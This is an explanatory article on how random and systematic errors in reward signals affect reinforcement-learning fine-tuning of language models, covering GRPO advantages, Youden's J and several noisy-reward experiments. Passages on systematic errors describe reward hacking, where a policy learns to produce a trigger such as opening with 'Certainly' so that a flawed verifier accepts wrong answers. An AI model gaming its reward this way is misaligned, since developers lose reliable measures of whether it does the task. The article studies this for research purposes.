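# Random versus biased reward errors in the reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

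## What are random and biased errors in a reward signal?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is one of the last stages in building a large language model. Earlier stages teach the model to continue text. In this stage, developers give the model a prompt, let it write several outputs, assign each output a number (the reward), and adjust the model so that outputs like those with high rewards become more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. For any prompt, it is a probability distribution over possible outputs. The method needs no worked solutions for the policy to imitate. Everything the policy learns about the task at this stage comes through the rewards, so errors in the rewards can end up in the model.

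Reward signals usually contain errors. An answer checker may reject a correct answer because of an odd format, a test suite may pass a broken program, and two people may disagree about which of two replies is better. Some of these errors are more or less random, while others follow a pattern that a policy may learn over thousands of tries, either along with the task or instead of it. Much of the research on flawed rewards concerns how much this difference matters.

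### Where rewards come from

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in two steps. Developers first train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, so that it predicts which output people prefer. They then train the policy with the reward model's score as its reward.

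*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for a variant that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For a maths problem, the function compares the final answer with an answer key. For a programming problem, it runs the program against tests. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made this approach popular. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers used rules to reward correct answers and correct formatting. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found such models prone to *reward hacking*, where the policy finds outputs that score well without doing the task. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they did use learned preference rewards in a final stage, for helpfulness and safety.

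Tasks in medicine, law and finance rarely have an answer key, so developers can write a rubric and have another language model, the *judge*, apply it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for medical tasks. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and each criterion has a positive or negative weight. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights, so a response that meets every good criterion and no bad one gets 1. Having people grade every output is slow, so human judgement mostly enters through answer keys, rubrics and the comparisons used to train reward models.

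In RLVR, whatever decides whether an output is correct is commonly called a *verifier*. It can be a rule, a test suite or a judge, and every kind makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the examples of a string-matching rule that treats "0.5" as different from "1/2" and of judges that can approve a response consisting of a single colon. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) points out that a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. What counts as a mistake also depends on the developer's goal. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the goal is valid reasoning rather than a correct final answer, a verifier makes an error when it accepts a right answer that rests on flawed steps.

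### One step of training

The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks a GRPO step into four parts. The policy samples a group of outputs for one prompt, the verifier or reward model scores each output, the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group, and then it updates the policy.

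The comparison produces a number for each output, its *advantage*:

advantage of output *i* = (reward of output *i* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage, which scored above their group's average, and lowers the probability of outputs with a negative advantage. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability.

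Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct. An error-free verifier returns two ones and six zeros, so the average reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433 under the formula in Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Dividing by seven instead of eight, another common convention, would give 1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

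With yes-or-no rewards, the advantages depend only on how many of the eight answers the verifier accepts:

| Answers accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The fewer responses in a group the verifier accepts, the more strongly each accepted response is reinforced. When the verifier accepts all of the responses or none of them, they all receive the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

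GRPO also has two mechanisms that limit how far training moves the policy. *Clipping* removes the incentive to change the probability of any piece of text too far in a single update. The *KL penalty* is a term in the objective that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, while Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained with no effective penalty. This choice affects how much damage reward errors can do, but a penalty that limits how far the policy moves in response to a bad reward also limits what it can learn from a good one.

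### False positives, false negatives and Youden's J

A yes-or-no verifier can reward a wrong output, which is a *false positive*, or withhold the reward from a correct one, which is a *false negative*. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the verifier as a noisy channel with a separate rate for each error. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The *true reward* is the reward an error-free verifier would have given.

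Rad and colleagues combine the two rates in a single number that statisticians know as Youden's J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. A verifier that accepts everything also has a J of 0, since its false-positive rate is 1. If J is negative, a wrong output is more likely to be rewarded than a correct one. J is a safer summary than accuracy. If a policy gets one answer in ten right, a verifier that rejects every answer is 90% accurate but has a J of 0.

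If the verifier accepts one of the six wrong answers in the group of eight, the three accepted answers each get 1.29 and the other five get −0.77. A third of the upward push then goes to a wrong answer. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two correct answers, the remaining correct answer gets 2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers.

One such step does little harm. It matters much more where the errors fall the next time, and the thousand times after that.

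### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors, and much of the later work follows this distinction. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or output. The standard way to simulate random errors in experiments is to flip the reward with a fixed probability. An error is *systematic* if its probability also depends on other features of the prompt or output, as when a verifier accepts numbers close to the right one or any output that contains a certain word. Systematic error is commonly called "bias", and the property that causes the error is called its *trigger*.

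Go back to the group with one false positive, and let the error land on a different wrong answer each time, whatever the answer contains. Any particular wrong answer gets 1.29 in one case out of six and −0.77 in the other five. That averages −0.43. Correct answers get 1.29 every time. The gap between correct and wrong has shrunk from 2.31 to 1.72, but it still points the right way. (Rad and colleagues derive a general formula for this gap, J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, and it gives the same figure: J is 5/6 here and the standard deviation is 0.484.)

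Now suppose that the verifier instead accepts every answer that opens with "Certainly", a trigger word that Egashira and colleagues used in their controlled experiments. One of the six wrong answers opens that way. The numbers for this group are the same as before, so nobody could tell from this group alone which kind of error had occurred. But wrong answers that open with "Certainly" now always get the same advantage as correct answers, here 1.29, so training makes them more common. Once four of the six wrong answers open with "Certainly", the verifier accepts six of the eight answers. Accepted answers now get 0.58, while the two wrong answers without the word get −1.73. If all eight answers come to open with "Certainly", they all receive full reward and every advantage is zero. The reward then no longer pushes the policy to change, although only two of the eight answers are correct.

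Along the way, the false-positive rate has risen from 1/6 to 4/6 to 1, and J has fallen from 0.83 to 0.33 to 0. Egashira and colleagues build the possibility of such changes into their definitions. Error rates stay constant through training under random error, but they can change under systematic error because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the error. When the error is systematic, a false-positive rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate halfway through.

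Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The objective does not discourage the policy from producing the trigger. Moya and colleagues show formally that if the verifier accepts every correct output, RLVR maximises the probability of acceptance. A policy with 60% correct outputs and no accepted errors therefore scores the same as one with 20% correct outputs and 40% accepted errors.

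The policy cannot exploit every systematic error. If a checker always rejects correct answers in a certain format, the policy gains nothing by triggering the error and can learn to write in another format. Wrong entries in an answer key are also systematic, since they recur each time training returns to the same prompts. Yang and colleagues show that the effect of a wrong key depends on which answers the policy is able to write. Suppose the key to the maths problem has 17 where the right answer is 19. If none of the eight answers is 17, the verifier rejects them all, every advantage is zero, and the prompt is wasted. If three of them are 17, those three get an advantage of 1.29 and the two correct answers get −0.77. Yang and colleagues call the wrong label inactive in the first case and active in the second.

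A systematic error can occur only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues also tested triggers that fire intermittently, and an error that affects half of all answers opening with "Certainly" is still systematic because it depends on the opening. Random errors can affect several outputs together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares random flips of single outputs with random flips of a whole group at once. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. In the group of eight, the correct answers would get −1.73 and the wrong ones 0.58, so that step would push the model toward the wrong answers. But the flip doesn't depend on what the answers contain, so over many groups the updates still favor correct answers as long as fewer than half the groups are flipped.

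Real verifiers seldom make purely random or purely biased errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye note that judge models are sensitive to the position of an answer and the phrasing of the instructions, so their errors are neither uniform nor independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on Qwen2.5 models' outputs to the same prompt. The errors clustered by the form of the answer, which looks like bias. Human raters also make both kinds of error. They contradict one another and sometimes themselves, and they may also share preferences that bias their ratings.

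### Offsets, distorted scales and two kinds of variance

A reward can be inaccurate and still do no harm. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the scores of all eight outputs for one prompt. The average also rises by 0.2 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change. Such an error is a problem only if it affects some outputs in the group and not others. If the judge adds 0.2 only to outputs longer than a page, for example, the offset no longer cancels.

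The same cancellation explains something odd about random flips. A statistician would call even these biased, since they change the expected reward. A wrong output no longer expects 0 but the false-positive rate, and a correct one no longer expects 1 but 1 minus the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi write this out:

expected reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

The first term is the same for every output in the group, so subtracting the group's average removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by J. This is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the average; dividing by the standard deviation introduces another factor. Flips can be treated as random error despite the shift because they raise the expected reward of all wrong outputs equally, so no wrong output becomes a better target than another.

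A reward model can also distort the distances between scores while keeping their order. If four outputs have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the reward model reports the squares, 1, 4, 9 and 16, the advantages change from −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 to −1.14, −0.62, 0.26 and 1.50. A stronger distortion, such as fourth powers, would even put the second-best output below the average. But the best output still scores highest, so a policy free to put all its probability on one output would pick the same one as before. A reward model that swaps the top two outputs, scoring the four as 1, 2, 4 and 3, gives numbers much closer to the truth than the squares but leads the policy to the wrong output. The usual measure of a reward model's *accuracy* detects only the swap. As Razin and colleagues define it, accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, regardless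 of the distances between the scores.

The distances between scores also affect how fast the policy learns. Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the spread of scores across the different outputs that the policy is likely to write for a prompt. The policy learns from this spread, and they prove that too little of it makes learning slow, however accurate the ranking. In discussions of noise, "variance" usually means the unwanted scatter in repeated scores of one output, as when a judge reads the same answer three times and gives it 6, 8 and 7. A perfectly consistent judge can still have very low reward variance if it gives every answer a score close to 7. Razin and colleagues also warn in a footnote against confusing reward variance with the variance of the gradient estimates, which is how much the computed update would differ from one sample of outputs to another.

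GRPO can give random errors as much influence as real differences in quality, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose a slightly inconsistent judge scores eight equally good answers, giving four of them 0.70 and the other four 0.71. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and 1. This noise pushes the policy as hard as a real split between four correct and four wrong answers would, but in no consistent direction if the judge's errors are random.

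### How training on flawed rewards can end

Researchers often measure the effect of training with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled outputs for a problem is correct. Egashira and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, on long sums with decimals. At ordinary sampling settings, its pass@1 was 20.6% and its pass@16 was 86.2%. After training with an error-free verifier, the figures were 85.6% and 91.0%. Most of the gain came from the model reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

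Egashira and colleagues compare training on flawed rewards with such an error-free run and sort the effects into three kinds. In a *delay*, the true reward lags behind but eventually reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then settles at a lower level, and more training of the same kind does not help. In a *collapse*, it falls during training, sometimes to almost nothing, and the model loses an ability it had. The reward from the flawed verifier can go up in all three cases. Researchers need an error-free verifier to tell them apart, so the controlled experiments use only tasks like arithmetic and short programs, where such a verifier exists or nearly does.

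## How much random error can training absorb?

Four research groups have trained language models on randomly flipped rewards and then tested them with an error-free verifier. Their results range from almost no loss in performance to a complete failure to learn.

Some groups report the share of rewards they flipped, and others report J. If the flips affect correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, J is 1 minus twice the flip rate, so flipping 40% of the rewards leaves a J of 0.2 and flipping half leaves 0.

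### Flips that hit a whole group

The best-known claim that training can absorb 40% noise comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 57,000 maths problems. The policy wrote four answers to each problem, and the researchers either flipped all four rewards, with a fixed probability, or left them all unchanged. They used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, without a KL penalty. In PPO, a second network called the critic predicts the reward, and an output's advantage depends on the difference between its reward and that prediction.

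Before training, the model scored 5% on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 maths problems. Its score peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions. At lower flip rates, it did about as well as the clean run and learned about as fast. At 50%, training collapsed. On two harder tests, GPQA and AIME 2024, the scores fluctuated so much that the run with 20% flips had a higher peak than the clean run.

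If a policy is right 5% of the time at the start of training, a flip rate of 40% means that only about 7% of the answers rewarded at that point are correct. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are correct and 30 of those get a reward, as do 380 of the 950 wrong answers.

But climbing from 5% to about 70% on this test may not take much information about correctness. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "We know that", without checking its answers. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept re-examining its work until it hit the length limit. Evidently the model could already solve most of these problems once it wrote out its reasoning. If we take 70.21% as the score the model can reach without checking, then checking answers added 5.6 points with clean rewards and only 1.8 with 40% of rewards flipped.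 By that measure, the noise removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking.

Plesner and colleagues, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also flipped whole groups, but with a different model and task and more repeated runs. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with 16 answers per problem, and tested it on another 90. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes, or −0.25 if the answer lacks a proper code block. The table gives the average of two fixed evaluations near the end of training, on a scale where 100 means every program passes every test. The untrained model scored 48.7.

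| Groups flipped | J | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 89.0 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to 1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to 1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to 0.3) |

The loss is small up to 30% noise and then grows quickly, but the intervals are wide. At 20%, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of almost three points to a small gain. At 50%, the four runs differed so much that the interval extends below the lowest possible score. The intervals reflect only the differences between training runs scored on the same 90 test problems, so a new set of problems would add uncertainty.

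These figures come from a revision of a paper that first appeared in April 2026. For most noise rates, the revised averages combine one original run with three later ones, which changed at least one comparison. In the original runs at 40% noise, the 8B model peaked at 76.9 and the smaller Qwen3 4B at 80.4, which suggested that the smaller model was more robust. With the later runs included, the 8B model's average peak is 81.7. The revision no longer draws any conclusion about model size, and it states that the results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

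At 40% noise, the model became less reliable but could still solve the problems. Its best pass@1, counting only programs that passed all three tests, was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for the clean runs. Its best pass@16 was 89.4%, the same as for the clean runs.

### Flips that hit single answers

Real verifiers seldom reverse their verdict on a whole group at once, so Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping, all at a rate of 10%. Each flip covered the whole group, one test for every answer in the group, all three tests of one answer, or one test of one answer. All four methods change an answer's expected reward by the same amount, but they differ in which errors occur together.

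| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, best and final score | GLM4 9B, best and final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 90.0, 88.4 | 90.5, 88.4 |
| The whole group | 89.1, 88.3 | 90.0, 89.5 |
| One test, for every answer | 89.3, 88.1 | 89.1, 86.9 |
| All tests of one answer | 86.4, 86.3 | 86.6, 83.5 |
| One test of one answer | 85.4, 85.2 | 87.5, 86.4 |

In both models, flips applied to each answer separately did more damage than flips applied to all answers to a question together. The last three rows rest on one or two runs each, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result is the opposite of what Lv and colleagues expected. They flipped whole questions because they thought flips of single answers would hardly act as noise and would only slow convergence.

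Single flips may do more harm than whole-group flips because of how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose the policy has mastered a problem and all 16 answers pass every test. Every advantage is then zero, whether the rewards are all correct or all flipped. But if only one answer's reward is flipped, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get 0.26 each. When rewards flip individually at a rate of 10%, 81% of groups contain at least one flip, so the policy keeps being updated on problems it already solves. These errors have no consistent direction, but they make each update less accurate. On problems where the policy is sometimes wrong, a whole-group flip reverses every comparison between right and wrong answers, while single flips scramble the ranking.

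Rad and colleagues flipped single answers too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using GRPO with eight answers per problem, clipping and no KL penalty. Each run made two passes through 10,239 training problems, which took 1,410 steps, and they ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the 594 test problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
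|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model improved whenever J was positive, barely changed at zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. But noise reduced its improvement much more than in Plesner and colleagues' group-flip runs. At a J of 0.7, it lost more than a quarter of the improvement it made without noise, while Qwen3 8B, the model in those runs, lost under 2% at a J of 0.6.

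The sharp fall at a J of −0.1 may have a second cause. Rad and colleagues note that a failing policy may write longer answers, and their software gave no reward to any answer that ran past the length limit. Those extra false negatives may have pushed the true J late in the run below the −0.1 they set.

### False positives against false negatives

Two rows in the table above have the same J but opposite kinds of error. The run in which the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs ended 1.4 points higher than the one in which it accepted 70% of wrong programs. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are more dangerous than false negatives.

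This order makes sense for a policy that usually fails. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct, which is close to the untrained model's success rate. If the verifier rejects 70% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 three times in ten. The rest of the time the verifier rejects all eight answers and the policy doesn't change, so the average advantage is 0.79. If the verifier instead accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones, the correct answer always gets a reward, but so do about five of the seven wrong ones, and the correct answer's average advantage is 0.59.

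Once the policy is usually right, as in a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the same arithmetic shows that false negatives do more harm than false positives at the same J. Rad and colleagues' theory also implies this. They calculate that late in training the share of wrong outputs shrinks as the inverse square of time if there are no false negatives, but only as the inverse of time if there are some. They cite these rates in support of their experimental result, but the rates imply that the verifier that did worse in the experiment would do better late in training. The rates and the result are compatible because the runs stopped at about 15% accuracy, long before that stage. The experiment therefore supports avoiding false positives early in training on hard problems, but it did not test a policy that is already good.

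Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations. In the April version of the paper, they interpreted the results as favoring *precision* over *recall*, meaning that a verifier should avoid accepting wrong programs even if it then rejects more correct ones. They withdrew this interpretation in the revised version because the experiment could not have tested it.

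The problem is how they added the errors. For each group, one random draw determined whether every failed test became a pass, and another determined whether every pass became a failure. If either change happens alone, all the programs get the same reward and the policy learns nothing about which are correct. If both happen, the rewards reverse. So false positives at 5% with false negatives at 50% have practically the same effect on the advantages as the reverse. The peak scores of such mirrored settings still differed by up to 2.6 points. Nothing in the design explains this difference, so it is a useful estimate of how much two single runs can differ by chance. Rad and colleagues drew their errors separately for each answer, so their comparison does not have this flaw.

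### Larger losses with a KL penalty

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found that most of their models tolerated less random error than the other groups' models. They trained five small models on maths problems from GSM8K and MATH and randomly flipped rewards, deciding separately for each answer. Most runs used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Their training objective included a KL penalty but no clipping. The table shows final accuracy, with false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% and 20% in the milder setting and 30% and 40% in the harsher one.

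| Model | Task | Clean rewards | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The smallest loss was 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B in the harsher setting. The largest was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at rates of 40% and 50%, where J is 0.1.

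Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Llama-3.2-3B did better with more noise than with less. When El Mansouri and colleagues applied a correction for the flips, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% at a J of 0.7, five points above its own clean run. They suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularization. The clean run may also have fallen short of what the model could do, in which case the losses measured against it are too small. But chance is unlikely to explain Qwen3-4B's loss of 27 points or the steady decline of the two smallest models over five levels of noise.

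### Why the results differ

At a J of 0.2 or 0.3, Lv's model lost about 4 points, Plesner's lost 8, Rad's lost more than half of its improvement, and one of El Mansouri's lost 27 points while another lost almost none. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed to these losses, but several of the differences probably matter.

One difference is how the teams flipped rewards. The two teams that reported the most tolerance flipped them for whole groups of answers, while the two that reported less tolerance flipped them for single answers. Plesner and colleagues compared the two methods at 10% noise and found a difference of a few points in the same direction.

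El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty of fixed weight, random flips in the reward lower the accuracy at which training settles. The flips weaken the training signal from the reward, while the penalty pulls the model toward the original as strongly as before. More training can't recover the lost accuracy. The other three groups used no KL penalty.

Clipping may help somewhat by limiting how far random errors can carry the policy in one round of updates. Plesner and colleagues show that if the policy has already moved the probability of a piece of text outside the permitted range, a clipped update and its later reversal together push the probability back toward that range instead of cancelling out. El Mansouri and colleagues tested clipping in a separate experiment and found that it made training steadier but did not correct the errors that the flips introduced. The lack of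 clipping is therefore unlikely to account for all of their losses.

The length of training matters as well. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through their data, with scores still rising at every positive J. They expect noisy runs to catch up eventually but say their experiments can't confirm it. Part of the large apparent loss in their table may therefore be a delay. Lv and colleagues' scores had levelled off within 150 steps. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, the policy trained on each of the 374 problems about 33 times, with the noise redrawn each time, so the errors on any one problem could average out over many draws.

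The role of the model family is less clear. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips, although it learned more slowly, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at 30%. They conclude that only models with strong reasoning ability are robust. But the same Llama model tolerated noise in Plesner and colleagues' coding experiment, where its peak scores ranged from 64.3 to 67.8 with noisy rewards, against 65.8 with clean ones. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model lost the least on MATH and a Qwen model lost the most. These results do not support a general rule that Qwen models tolerate noise and Llama models don't. A model's ability at the particular task may matter more, since Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on Lv and colleagues' maths problems even with clean rewards. Qwen2.5 models may also have seen the MATH-500 problems before, which a later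 section examines.

Finally, Lv and colleagues compare peak scores, while Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues compare scores at the end of training, and this choice can change the conclusion. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with half the groups flipped, the average peak was 59.9, which is 11 points above the untrained model. At the last common evaluation, the average was 34.7, which is 14 points below it. The peaks alone would suggest that coin-toss rewards had taught the model to program. Some of the early gain may be better formatting, because the researchers never flipped the penalty for a missing code block. A model can also fall from its peak with clean rewards, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the same study, from 65.8 to 50.5.

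Peak scores also flatter noisy training because the researchers picked the best checkpoint with the error-free verifier, which a developer may not have.

### What "robust to 40% noise" means

In Lv and colleagues' experiment, one model's best score on one maths test fell by 3.8 points when rewards were reversed for a random 40% of the questions. Plesner and colleagues found a larger drop from the same kind of noise on a coding task. So training can work despite a great deal of random error, but 40% usually lowers the model's score.

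The phrase does not mean that 40% of the answers in an answer key can be wrong. A wrong answer in the key causes the same error every time its problem comes up, whereas the researchers in these experiments drew new flips each time. Lv and colleagues could not have observed the effect of this repetition, because their runs of 150 steps, with 128 questions per step, covered only about 19,000 of their 57,000 problems.

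It also doesn't mean that a verifier with 60% accuracy is good enough, since a verifier can be that accurate and still have a J of 0.

Developers also have little room to misjudge the error rate. At 40% flips J is 0.2, at 50% it is zero, and at 55% it is −0.1, the value at which Rad and colleagues' model lost nearly all its ability. A developer who estimates a verifier's error rate at 40%, give or take 15 percentage points, does not know whether training will improve the model or ruin it.

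## Why does random error slow learning instead of redirecting it?

Lv and colleagues flipped 40% of the rewards in one training run. At the start of that run, only about 7% of the rewarded answers were correct, but the model still learned because random errors don't favor any particular wrong answer. Over many groups, the errors largely average out, leaving a weaker version of the correct signal.

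### What remains after averaging

Under random errors, an answer's expected reward is the false-positive rate plus J × its true reward. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In a large group, the average reward is then the false-positive rate plus J × (1 − *p*). Subtracting it leaves:

- for a correct answer, J × *p*
- for a wrong answer, −J × (1 − *p*)

The false-positive rate has dropped out. With an error-free verifier, the same steps give *p* and −(1 − *p*), so the errors only multiply both numbers by J. Two unrelated wrong answers still get the same expected advantage, so training does not favor one over the other.

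El Mansouri and colleagues prove a matching result for the update. In Dr.GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected gradient under random flips is exactly J times the clean gradient, so it points the same way but is shorter. In ordinary GRPO, the factor is J × (clean standard deviation ÷ noisy standard deviation).

That second factor differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose the verifier flips 20% of its verdicts on correct and wrong answers alike, so that J is 0.6. A prompt that the policy gets right half the time keeps 60% of its clean signal. A prompt that it gets right 10% or 90% of the time keeps 41%, and one at 1% or 99% keeps 15%. Random error therefore changes the total update in GRPO a little by moving weight toward prompts of medium difficulty, but on each prompt the update still pushes the policy from wrong answers toward correct ones.

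### A prompt that the policy usually gets wrong

By Rad and colleagues' formula, the expected advantages of correct and wrong answers in a large group differ by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the verifier accepts a share *q* of all answers, σ is the square root of *q* × (1 − *q*).

The table applies this to a prompt that the policy answers correctly 10% of the time. All three flawed verifiers have a J of 0.6.

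| Verifier | Accepted, out of 100 answers | Correct among the accepted | σ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| Flips 20% of all verdicts | 26 | 8 | 0.44 | 1.37 |
| Rejects 40% of correct answers | 6 | 6 | 0.24 | 2.53 |
| Accepts 40% of wrong answers | 46 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The gap is more than twice as large with false negatives alone as with false positives alone. On a hard prompt where only 10 of 100 answers are correct, a false-negative rate of 40% removes four deserved rewards, while a false-positive rate of 40% adds 36 undeserved ones. Those 36 rewards make the scores vary much more, and GRPO divides by that variation, which shrinks the gap.

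Dr.GRPO would have a gap of 0.6 with each of the three flawed verifiers, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. False positives would still do harm, because individual updates would scatter more around the same average push.

For a prompt that the policy gets right 90% of the time, the last two gaps swap. They are equal, at 1.31, when the policy is right 50% of the time.

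The formula also assumes large groups, which makes the verifier that rejects correct answers look better than it should. That verifier accepts only 6% of answers, so 61% of groups of eight contain no accepted answer, and the policy learns nothing from them. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the gap is 2.33 with clean rewards, 1.21 with 20% flips, 1.47 with false negatives alone and 1.12 with false positives alone. The order stays the same, but the gap with false negatives is now only 1.3 times the gap with false positives, down from 2.1 times.

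### The law of motion

To see where training ends, Rad and colleagues track *p*, the probability of a wrong answer, from step to step. They reduce the policy to one adjustable number per prompt, the log-odds of a wrong answer, or log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

An average update lowers the log-odds by the learning rate × *p*(1 − *p*) × the gap. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is there because the policy learns from comparing right answers with wrong ones, and it needs some of each. Turning the change in log-odds into a change in probability brings in *p*(1 − *p*) a second time, since log-odds near either extreme must move a long way to change the probability much. Together:

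rate of change of *p* = −learning rate × (J ÷ σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, or zero at the two extremes. The sign of J therefore settles the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they vanish.
- If J is zero, the average push is zero and *p* has no tendency to move.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers spread until they are all that the policy writes.

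Rad and colleagues call the switch at zero a *phase transition*, the physics term for an abrupt change of behavior at a critical value. The accuracy that the policy eventually approaches changes abruptly there, while the speed of learning passes smoothly through zero. A policy with a J of 0.01 therefore moves toward perfect accuracy, but very slowly.

For the same reason, the equation can't explain the size of the collapse in their own experiment. At a J of −0.1, it predicts a decline about a third as fast as the improvement at 0.3, where the model gained 1.8 to 3.2 points. The model should therefore have lost about a point, but it lost 12.6. The equation predicted the right direction, but something else must have sped up the fall. The most likely cause is the extra false negatives that the length limit produced as answers grew longer.

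The equation leaves *p* unchanged at 0 and 1, whatever the value of J. At 0, the policy never solves the prompt, so it produces no correct answers to reinforce, and better rewards don't help. There is nothing left to correct at 1 because the policy always solves the prompt.

A real policy has many ways of being right and many ways of being wrong. Rad and colleagues group them into recurring solution paths and arrive at the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

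rate of change of a path's share = share × (its fitness − the average fitness)

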